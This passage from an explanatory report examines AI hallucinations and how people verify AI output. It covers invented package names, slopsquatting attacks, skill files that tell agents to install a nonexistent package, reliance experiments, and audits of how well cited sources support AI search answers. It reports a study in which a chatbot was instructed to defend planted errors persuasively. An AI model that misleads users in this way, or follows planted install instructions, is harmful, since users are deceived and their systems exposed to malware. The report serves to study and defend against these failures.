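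This result is evidence that errors don't always grow along a chain, but the setup was favourable. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then answered the same question again. The reminder program in the contract example, by contrast, receives only one date and has no contract to compare it with.

Agents that discuss a question can also spread a falsehood. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim when it relies on the claim, but not when it mentions the claim to reject it. The paper defines false consensus as adoption across the agents that stays above a set threshold for several rounds. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adds that agents may take agreement among themselves as evidence that a claim is correct. If one agent invents a wrong figure and four others copy it, all five agree, but the figure still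 has only one source. More connections between agents don't necessarily help, since they carry reliable and unreliable claims alike.

### Software packages that do not exist

Made-up software packages are among the best-measured false outputs that other programs act on. A package is ready-made code that a programmer can install with one command from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist.

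The team then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. Names that come back every time are persistent errors, and the package attack in OWASP's 2025 list depends on them.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The lowest rate was nearly the same as the best model's in the earlier study. The invented names included 104 that all five models produced, so asking a second company's model for the same code would often not expose them. These results come from one researcher's preprint. The models also worked without looking anything up, and an agent that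 searches the registry first might do much better.

An invented package name is fairly harmless while nobody owns it, because the install command fails with an error message. Once an attacker registers the name, a tactic security researchers call slopsquatting, the same command succeeds and no longer exposes the mistake. Neither registry reviews first-time uploads, and installing a package can run any code its publisher included.

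So far, people seem to have registered few of the names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 (1.1%) had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers protecting the names. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

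A single invented name can still reach many people. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a test in which the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name huggingface-cli and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Alibaba copied the install command into the documentation of one of its projects. The same article describes PhantomRaven, exposed in October 2025, as one of the first large malware campaigns in which researchers recognised slopsquatting.

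Having a program look up each package name before installing it fails as soon as an attacker has registered the name, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. The check can also fail without an attacker. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends the package tabula for extracting tables from PDF files, when the package that does this is tabula-py. A package called tabula exists, but it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012.

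*Names Can Hurt* (2026) suggests that such cases are common, at least for coding models that run on a programmer's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of the 823 package names in the test as suspect, and about half of those existed in the registry. A flag does not prove an error, though. The most frequent one was for "pil", and correct code uses the name PIL to load a real package called Pillow. Churilov corrected a similar mistake in earlier versions of his paper, which had counted 26 correctly used names as inventions shared by all five models. A useful check therefore needs to go beyond searching for the name and establish that the package is the one the programmer meant and that its publisher is trustworthy.

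### False instructions that stay in storage

A false statement in an agent's memory can influence every later session that loads it. Skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, work in much the same way. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces an invented package called react-codeshift to October 2025, when someone added 47 model-written skills to a public code repository. At least two of them told the agent to run react-codeshift, a name that blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

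By January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories, mostly direct copies of the original, along with a Japanese translation. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to automatic copying and scanning, and then one to four a day. He concludes from the later downloads that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, but his chart covers less than a week, download counts don't show who made a request, and his company sells protection against such attacks.

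Correcting a stored falsehood takes more than running the task again. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases in which an agent strays from its task because of a one-off mistake from those in which the cause remains in something the agent will read again. Restarting the task will probably fix a one-off mistake, but if the cause is in a stored document, the agent will read that document again. Deleting the document does not undo emails the agent has already sent or changes it has made to records.

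### Why organisations leave the gap open

Human reviewers can't keep up with the volume of model output. If a model fills in 5,000 records a day and a person needs two minutes to compare each one with its source, full review takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Doubling the number of records may cost the company little in computing, but it would require another 21 reviewers. A company that adopted the model to save labour is unlikely to hire that many people to check it.

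Answers also go unchecked because each developer can assume that someone else has checked them. In the contract example, the developer of the reminder program assumes that the database is right, and the database's developer assumes that whoever supplies a date has checked it. Both assumptions made sense when a clerk typed the date with the contract on the desk, but not after a model replaced the clerk. Neither program had to change, so nobody had a reason to reconsider the assumptions. Similarly, in the react-codeshift case, people who copied the file may well have assumed that its author had tried the command. The installer asks for confirmation before it downloads a new package, but as Eriksen notes, an agent answers yes, and so would most people.

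Finally, doubts can disappear when one step passes its result to the next. A model's draft might give the deadline as "4 March or 3 April, depending on the date format". The schema has room for only one date, so the reminder program receives 3 April with no sign that the date was uncertain. El Hamraoui and colleagues explain that developers like fixed schemas because the next step can read the value directly instead of interpreting free text. Developers can add a field for doubts or a confidence score, but it will help only if a person or a rule for automatic release acts on it.

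### When automatic acceptance is reasonable

Some errors are quick to detect and do little harm. When a model writes a function that sorts a list of customers by name, a programmer can test it automatically on lists whose correct order is known. If the function fails, the model tries again, and only a few seconds are lost. Reading every draft before running the tests would waste time, as would checking a command for misspellings that would only produce an error message.

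This depends on what the tests cover. If a model misunderstands the request and writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass tests that contain the same misunderstanding. Even a test that would expose a malicious package can come too late, because the package can run its code during installation. Automatic acceptance therefore makes most sense for work that runs in isolation, where a later step will probably catch a mistake before it affects anything outside. The cancellation date meets neither condition, because no later step compares it with the contract and the company can't reopen a missed deadline.

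## What counts as verification, and what gets people to do it

Verifying an answer requires evidence whose errors do not depend on how the answer was produced. In the contract example, a person who checks the cancellation date by opening the contract finds the mistake. A person who asks the model to read the date again gets 3 April a second time, but has not verified it, because the model produced both readings in the same way.

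### Why independence matters

Suppose a model and a second source each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. Their agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct if they rarely get the same questions wrong.

| Share of the model's errors that the second source repeats | They agree on | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.6% |
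| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The second source is equally accurate in every row. If its errors are independent, an answer both sources give is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If it repeats every one of the model's errors, agreement is no evidence that the answer is right, although users would probably find it very reassuring that the two sources never disagree. Agreement is slightly stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because independent sources that are both wrong will seldom give the same wrong name or date.

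### Six common checks

Independence comes in degrees, and a check can expose one kind of error while repeating another.

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it would probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model "are you sure?" | Some slips and invented details | Anything the model has learned wrongly |
| Asking a second model | Details that the first model made up at random | Misconceptions and outdated facts common in training text |
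| Opening the cited page | Invented sources and misquotations | Mistakes on the page itself |
| Recomputing a sum | Arithmetic mistakes | Wrong inputs or the wrong formula |
| Running tests on code | Results that differ from what the tests expect | Misunderstandings built into the tests |
| Checking a formal proof | Gaps and invalid steps | A formal statement that doesn't say what the reader had in mind |

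Asking the model "Are you sure?" is the weakest of these. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models often changed their answers when users challenged them or asked again. A change shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one, and a user who challenges a correct answer may end up with a wrong one. Getting the same answer again is only weak evidence that it is correct, because a model can also repeat an error.

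A second model is better at catching random fabrications, since two models are unlikely to invent the same birthday. It may be no better than the first at catching a popular misconception, because companies train their models on much of the same text. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, which shows that different models can make the same error.

Opening the cited page takes the user outside the model, but the model chose the page. If the page still gives last year's rate of asylum support, the user may take the model's outdated figure as confirmed. It can also be hard to know which page to open. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, listed more sources than they cited in the text, and ChatGPT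 sometimes gave no references.

Repeating a calculation does not check the numbers that went into it. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose delivery vehicles by the ratio of cargo space to length, with the rear seats folded down. The model they used, GPT-3.5, tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up. Repeating the division would have produced the same wrong ranking, but looking up the cargo space could have revealed the error.

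Tests have a similar weakness, as in the earlier example of a model that misunderstands a request and then writes both the code and the tests. The computer runs the code independently of the model, but someone still has to decide what the output should be.

Formal proof is the strictest check in the table. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a fluent but invalid argument fails. The remaining risk is that the claim was mistranslated from ordinary language into the formal statement. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative for natural numbers, although ordinary subtraction can give a negative result. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

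### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can verify everything a chatbot writes. *The Decision to Verify* cites an estimate by Joko and colleagues that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. So people need a way to decide which claims to check.

Let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* the probability that the check would catch the error if there is one, and *L* the loss if a wrong answer stands. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check that costs *C*, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because some errors still get through. Checking is worthwhile when

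*C* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of errors, and a wrong answer would cost $200. The check is worth at most 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8, or about 16 minutes for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. If the chance of an error is 1%, the limit falls to $1.60, or about three minutes.

The rule accounts for independence through *d*. If asking "are you sure?" would expose only one error in ten, it is worth at most $1 in the first example. Against a persistent error, *d* is close to zero, so asking is worth almost nothing, even though it takes only a few seconds.

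The rule assumes that a check never rejects a correct answer. If it does so with probability *f*, at a cost of *M* each time, the limit falls by (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*. In the first example, a 5% false-alarm rate and a cost of $40 per false alarm would lower the limit by $1.90, to $6.10. The rule also treats a $20,000 loss as exactly 100 times as bad as a $200 loss. That may suit a large company, but a farmer who would lose his livelihood should be willing to pay more for a check than the formula gives.

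Some evidence suggests that the effort of checking affects what people do. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with a total of 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it. This roughly fits the rule, since an explanation saves no effort if it is as hard to follow as the original problem.

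### Why users rarely know *p*

*L* is usually the easiest to estimate of the three quantities that determine the limit. A farmer knows roughly what his crop is worth but has much less idea how likely a particular answer about herbicides is to be wrong.

A published error rate isn't enough to decide which answers to check, because it is an average. A model might be wrong 5% of the time overall, but 1% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 41% of the time on the rest. If a check catches 80% of errors and a wrong answer costs $200, a check is worth up to $1.60 on an easy question and $65.60 on a hard one. Someone who uses the average will spend up to $8 on either. If a check costs $5, they will waste money checking every easy answer. If it costs $20, they will check nothing, even though the hard answers are well worth checking at that price.

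Models phrase right and wrong answers in much the same way, so the answers give users few clues about which ones to check. Most participants in *The Decision to Verify* mentioned intuition when explaining how they chose what to check, such as a sense that an answer sounded wrong. They were also poor at guessing which questions were too hard for the chatbot, as described earlier.

Experience can also go out of date, so a user who learned last year where a chatbot goes wrong may now be checking the wrong things. For that experiment, the researchers had planned to use questions that chatbots had failed in an earlier collection, but newer models could answer most of them, and the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

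More specific information seems to help. Blanchard and colleagues report that in work by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people spot errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains. These descriptions give the user a separate *p* for each type of question, but someone has to measure the failures first and measure them again when the model changes.

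### Using one AI system to check another

In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots or the AI summaries above search results, tended to answer more accurately. The number of ordinary websites they visited had no measurable relationship with accuracy. The researchers conclude that checking with other AI tools can be an alternative strategy, but their results offer only limited support for it as a remedy for overreliance.

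The association was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of AI pages went with about 22% higher odds of a correct answer (p = .008). The association was clearest when the original chatbot was right (p = .019), and was much smaller and not statistically significant when it was wrong (p = .329). A second AI source may therefore have helped mainly by reassuring people who would otherwise have rejected a correct answer.

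The pattern also held only when comparing different people. Participants who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but a given participant did no better on questions where they consulted more than usual. Perhaps people who use several AI tools are better at this sort of question for other reasons. The browser extension recorded which pages people visited but not the answers they saw, so the data can't confirm this or rule it out.

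Web search probably did poorly partly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia and the chatbot said Venezuela, but a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela ahead of Colombia. The researchers think that many participants stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. A website and a chatbot can be independent on most questions, but here their errors overlapped by design, so the result isn't a reason to avoid looking things up.

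Searching the web can mislead people even without a chatbot, because a check is only as reliable as the pages it finds. The paper cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made participants 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

Some people use AI to check the news rather than to check another model's answer. This can satisfy the independence condition better, because the model did not write the story. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In each session, participants judged whether headline-image pairs were real or fake, discussed each pair for up to nine rounds with a chatbot that could search the web, and judged it again. They then judged new pairs without help.

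The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 21% during the assisted part. By week 4, however, accuracy on the new, unassisted pairs was 15.3% lower than in week 0, mainly because participants got worse at spotting fakes. About a quarter of participants felt that they were improving. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* gives the decline as 15 percentage points instead. If accuracy started at 80%, a 15% fall would leave 68%, while a 15-point fall would leave 65%.

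This result is worrying, but it doesn't establish that using AI to check news erodes people's skill. Every participant used the chatbot, so no comparison group shows how accuracy would have changed without it. The study also measured unassisted accuracy through participants' first judgements before each conversation, and these did not change significantly. If people had lost the skill, those judgements should presumably have worsened too. A decline that appears only after the conversations could come from fatigue or from getting used to waiting for the chatbot's view.

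Before the study that found the 21% gain, the researchers tested the chatbot on 55 pairs and removed the six it misclassified. Participants therefore used it only on pairs it had already classified correctly, so the study can't show what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

### Sources, explanations and visible contradictions

Telling people to check more would do little to make checking easier or improve their poor estimates of *p*, so designers have tried changing what appears on the screen.

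Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Each participant saw different kinds of responses.

This experiment produced the pattern that Blanchard's review reported, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did. A designer would want the effect that sources had, and it makes sense if a link makes an answer easier to check. Explanations and sources both raised participants' confidence and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question.

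When an explanation contradicted itself, participants relied less on wrong answers than when Theta gave no explanation. The contradictions occurred naturally in text from real AI systems, so those answers may have differed in other ways too. Visible contradictions are a useful warning, but a fluent, false answer may well contain none.

Sources may not work as well outside an experiment of this kind. The chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* always gave links, yet they accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited. Participants preferred to run their own searches or not to look at all. Links can make an answer look well supported even when nobody opens them.

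### Highlighting, disclaimers and hidden answers

Uncertainty highlighting is meant to show users where *p* is high. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues colour-coded the model's answers about vehicles according to the model's confidence in each part. Participants who saw the highlighting spotted incorrect information substantially more often and made better decisions. Most other measures, such as time taken, hardly changed. The experiment dates from spring 2023, so the model was much weaker than current ones.

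Highlighting did less well in a broader comparison. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of beans. Participants first answered by themselves. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. Chance decided whether they saw plain advice or one of three modified versions:

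- a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the answer
- highlighting of the words about which the model was uncertain
- an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left the reader to work out the conclusion

The interventions reduced overreliance, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice. Suppose a warning cuts Ada's acceptance rate from 70% to 35% for right and wrong answers alike. She now accepts 7 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 14, which halves her overreliance. But she also accepts only 28 of the 80 right answers instead of 56, so the number of answers she handles correctly falls from 62 to 41. A company could present this as a success by reporting only the drop in overreliance.

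Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance of the three interventions, and participants liked the advice less with it. Implicit answers made people rely more on their own judgement but take significantly longer. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice.

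Highlighting helped people choose a car but did little for logic questions. One likely reason is that a user who sees a highlighted cargo space knows which number to look up. In a logical argument, the reasoning may not fail at the words where the model's confidence was low, and the reader has nothing to look up anyway. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and different ways of choosing what to highlight.

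Every participant in Bo's experiment answered alone first, including those who saw plain advice. The researchers did this to make people engage with the task, since showing the advice straight away can produce artificially high overreliance. This may have left less overreliance for the interventions to reduce than there would be in ordinary use.

Disclaimers appeal to organisations because they cost almost nothing. Bo's result is a little more encouraging than the result from medical students, who ignored a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, perhaps because Bo's disclaimer told people what to do. Disclaimers may also give organisations less legal protection than they hope. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.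 They conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations verify what their systems tell people, not merely on whether they disclosed that errors were possible.

### Delays and first guesses

Cognitive forcing functions make it harder to accept an answer automatically. An interface might delay the AI's answer, show it only on request, or ask users to commit to their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* reports that such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But it cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. Three forcing measures all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They did particularly badly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

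These measures slow acceptance but don't reduce the effort of verifying. That can be enough for a puzzle, where a few more seconds of thought may expose a wrong answer, but it will help less with a factual question. The farmer could have waited a minute, or written down a first guess about herbicides, and still not known that the product would kill his sesame. In *The Decision to Verify*, every participant had to wait ten seconds before moving on, and almost a third still never opened an ordinary website. This is only weak evidence, because the wait was meant to ensure that participants saw the chatbot's answer, and there was no comparison group without it.

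A first guess is useful because it records what the user thought before the AI could influence them. If the AI's answer differs, the user has a specific reason to look further, but if the answers match, both may have made the same tempting mistake, such as saying the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

A chatbot could also ask questions instead of giving verdicts. In the MIT study, people whose chatbot asked them questions tended to show better unassisted judgement later, although the questions sometimes slowed them down. Danry described this to MIT News as "a trade-off between speed and effort". The researchers found the pattern by analysing conversations afterwards, so it could also reflect the kind of participant who prompts a chatbot to ask questions.

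### Watching how people use the answers

Most of these measures interrupt everyone, including people who already check carefully. A system that could recognise careless use might interrupt only when necessary. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of careless use in mouse and keyboard activity.

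The researchers gave 77 participants three tasks and a chatbot with deliberate errors. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The article task contained 11 errors and the travel task 20, while the ranking task used an incorrect order. A browser extension recorded actions such as clicks, scrolling, copying and pauses. They then scored how far the errors had affected each person's final work, and used a clustering program to find sequences of actions that went with high or low scores.

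They describe five patterns. In the travel task, people with high overreliance scores often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. People with lower scores pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Those with low scores also tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot, and their edits were more precise. In the ranking task, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item, while those with low scores read its answer once and then worked alone.

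In the fifth pattern, people paused for a long time and then questioned the chatbot, but ended up accepting its ranking. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so further questions could only produce more support for the same mistake.

The patterns are associations from a small and mostly young group, and some are based on very few people. The clearest signs also differed by task. For example, frequent pasting stood out in the travel task, while careful early reading appeared in both the travel and article tasks. Using these patterns to judge an individual employee would be premature.

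Even a much better version would measure the user's behaviour rather than the accuracy of the answer. Liu and colleagues could call the behaviour overreliance because they had planted the errors themselves. Someone who copied a correct itinerary paragraph by paragraph would have left much the same clicks without overrelying on the chatbot. A user may also read slowly, edit every sentence and still leave a false admission price in place. The logs could help determine when to suggest a check, but someone would still have to look up the price.

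## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

The usual method of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot searches for documents before it answers. It can look up an admission price, for example, and show the user the source. RAG can make answers more accurate and easier to check, but the process can fail at several points, and the answer may look just as well sourced when it does.

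### From documents to a cited answer

Suppose an online shop builds an assistant that answers customers' questions about its policies. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits the shop's documents into passages of perhaps 200 words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the software stores them all in an index.
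3. A customer asks, "Can I send back a lamp after three weeks?" The same embedding model turns the question into a vector.
4. The software compares the question's vector with those in the index and retrieves the closest few passages.
5. It puts these passages and the question into the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer from the passages.
6. The model writes an answer.
7. The system attaches citations. The model may add them as it writes, or a separate program may look for matching pages afterwards.

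A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and a passage's vector **d**:

similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|).

The cosine similarity between a question's vector and a passage's vector equals 1 when they point in the same direction and is lower when the texts have less in common. A high value means that the passage is probably about the same subject as the question, but it is not evidence that the passage is true. Last year's returns policy and this year's may differ by a single number, so their vectors will be almost identical. The system can't identify the current policy unless it also uses dates.

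Some systems match words instead of embeddings, and AI search tools usually start from a web search. The pages a system cites may differ from the ones it used. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a chatbot apparently visited from those it cited, and warns against treating the citations as a complete record.

### Where the process fails

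A retrieved source may be false or out of date, like a page that still gives the old rate of asylum support. Some sources are also written by language models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified as AI-generated about 16% of the readable pages that AI search tools cited, and 27.8% of the citations from Microsoft's Copilot. Classifiers of AI text make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if a language model wrote the page, the page's errors are less likely to be independent of the chatbot's.

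It is less clear whether AI search generally picks worse sources than ordinary search. Two teams compared the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, with the ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, above the 0.61 average for the whole first page of results but slightly below the top three results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found that the top five results for health questions were slightly better than the overviews' sources on four of six quality measures. People mostly read the top few results, so the overviews' sources are probably a little weaker than what they would otherwise have read. But the differences are small, and even an excellent website can have outdated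 pages.

A system can also fail to retrieve the right passage. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that retrieves facts from a database of foods, chemicals and diseases, extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. When someone asked "why is spinach good for gout?", the software recognised gout as a disease but did not recognise spinach as a food, so it never looked spinach up. A model can still write a fluent paragraph about spinach from what it learned in training. The chatbot's interface listed the terms the software had recognised, so a careful user could notice that spinach was missing. Most chatbots show no such list. Even with one, users can't notice that a fact is missing if neither the retrieved material nor their own knowledge contains it.

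Even with the right passage in its prompt, a model may misread it or follow something it learned in training instead. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview that described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although according to the cited pages the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Earlier crewed missions did orbit the Moon, so the model may have followed a familiar pattern, but the answer alone isn't enough to tell. Such errors are probably not rare, since models in the Structured Output Benchmark described earlier also made mistakes when given the relevant text.

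Sometimes the cited page doesn't contain the claim. In an example from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. The advice might have come from the model's training or from a page the system retrieved but did not cite.

Finally, some questions need an inference that no passage states. Full Fact asked chatbots how many migrants had reached the United Kingdom in small boats in the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber, Gemini answered 12,210 on 4 August. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. Citations for both numbers would have been accurate even though the answer was wrong.

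### Checking support claim by claim

Support checking is an automatic test of whether an answer is faithful to its sources. A program first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own, so "It opens at ten" becomes "The museum opens at ten". A model then decides whether the cited text entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. The result is

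support rate = number of claims the cited text entails / number of claims checked.

Real checkers usually apply a looser standard than this. Xu's team counted a claim as supported if the cited pages stated it directly or backed it in broader terms. They counted it as unsupported if the pages contradicted it, did not mention it or disagreed with one another about it, as when two cited pages gave different release years for the film *Good Grief*.

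In a hypothetical case, the shop cut its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 September, but the old policy page is still in the index. The shop's assistant retrieves that page and gives an answer containing five claims.

| Claim in the answer | Does the cited page support it? | Is it true now? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return an item within 30 days | Yes | No, the limit is 14 days |
| They need the receipt | Yes | Yes |
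| Refunds go to the original payment card | Yes | Yes |
| Customers can't return sale items | Yes | Yes |
| Customers pay the return postage | Yes | Yes |

The answer is completely faithful, with a support rate of 5/5, or 100%, but only four of its five claims are true. The false claim is the one the customer asked about. If she sends the lamp back after three weeks, the shop will refuse it.

Suppose the model gives the correct limit of 14 days but still cites the old page. All five claims are true, but the support rate falls to 80%. A shop that used support rates to choose between the two answers would send the customer the wrong one. Improving the checker won't solve this, because it can only compare the answer with the old page. Someone has to remove the old page from the index or check it against the current policy.

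### How often the sources support the answer

Three audits in 2026 tested AI Overviews in roughly this way. Xu's team entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April and got 7,583 overviews. Agnoli's team used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the AI company Oumi's analysis of 1,609 overviews, which the *New York Times* requested. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers.

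| Audit | Questions | Text used as evidence | Checker | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of the overview's cited pages | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11% of claims |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | Only the fragments that the citations pointed to | HallOumi++ | 33% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Pages cited for the statement | HallOumi | 53% of cited statements |

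The gap between 11% and 53% is partly due to differences in method. If a fact appears on a cited page but outside the fragment the citation points to, Xu's method counts it as support and Oumi's does not. Agnoli's checker was also stricter than human coders, finding support for 54 of 100 sampled statements where the coders found support for 67. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that about 43% of cited statements lacked support, with a wide margin of error (31% to 55%).

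Support rates also depend on the questions asked. Health had the highest support rate of any topic in Xu's audit, at 95%, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews of trending searches. HealthBench questions are long and often contain details about a particular patient. Neither audit shows how well overviews support their answers to the health questions people ordinarily ask.

Two human annotators checked 100 of the program's verdicts, and the final human label agreed with 98, but Xu's 11% is still uncertain. The researchers left out social media and video pages, some of which may have contained the missing facts. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some other pages had changed before the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because weather pages had updated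 their temperatures and forecasts. On the other hand, the program missed about 17% of the facts when it split a sample of overviews into claims, and nobody knows how many of those had support.

A support rate also depends on which statements it includes. Agnoli's figures leave out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. If these count as unsupported, the share of classifiable factual statements for which the checker found support falls from 47% to about a third. Overviews also lacked sources more often on questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

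Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. Overviews in Xu's audit contained about 13 claims on average. If every overview had exactly 13 claims, each with an independent 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of overviews would be fully supported. In fact, 42% were, partly because lengths vary and probably also because unsupported claims cluster in certain answers.

### Support and accuracy in the same answers

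Oumi measured both whether overviews were correct and whether their sources supported them. It used GPT-5 to compare each overview with SimpleQA's answer key, and 91% were graded correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Most of the other correct overviews contained at least one claim that a reader could not confirm from the cited fragments. "Correct" here refers only to the question asked, so an unsupported extra claim could be true or false. In overviews with the wrong answer, the sources supported about half of the claims.

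Support and accuracy also moved in opposite directions when Google changed the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across the two models, the share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%. The share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, while the share that were correct but had an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, but they are shares of all 158 overviews. The shares of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%.

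The Oumi study has weaknesses. The company sells tools for building checkers like the one it used, and it tested its judges by hand on only a small sample. A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble ordinary searches. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a version Google has corrected. This answers the objection about errors but not the one about ordinary searches.

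Agnoli's team found almost no correlation (.01) between support and accuracy across its health overviews. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as those with sources. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria and agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another. The team suggests that Gemini may rely more on its training than on the retrieved pages, or that the system may write an answer and then look for citations to match. The team can't distinguish between these explanations from its data.

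Unsupported claims may still be more likely to be false than supported ones. The accuracy score included points for content that the physicians expected to see, and omissions accounted for 89% of the points that overviews lost. A support checker tests only what is in the answer, so an overview can have a perfect support rate and omit the most important warning. Mistakes by the two automatic judges would also weaken any correlation. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made such a claim.

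### What journalists found in news answers

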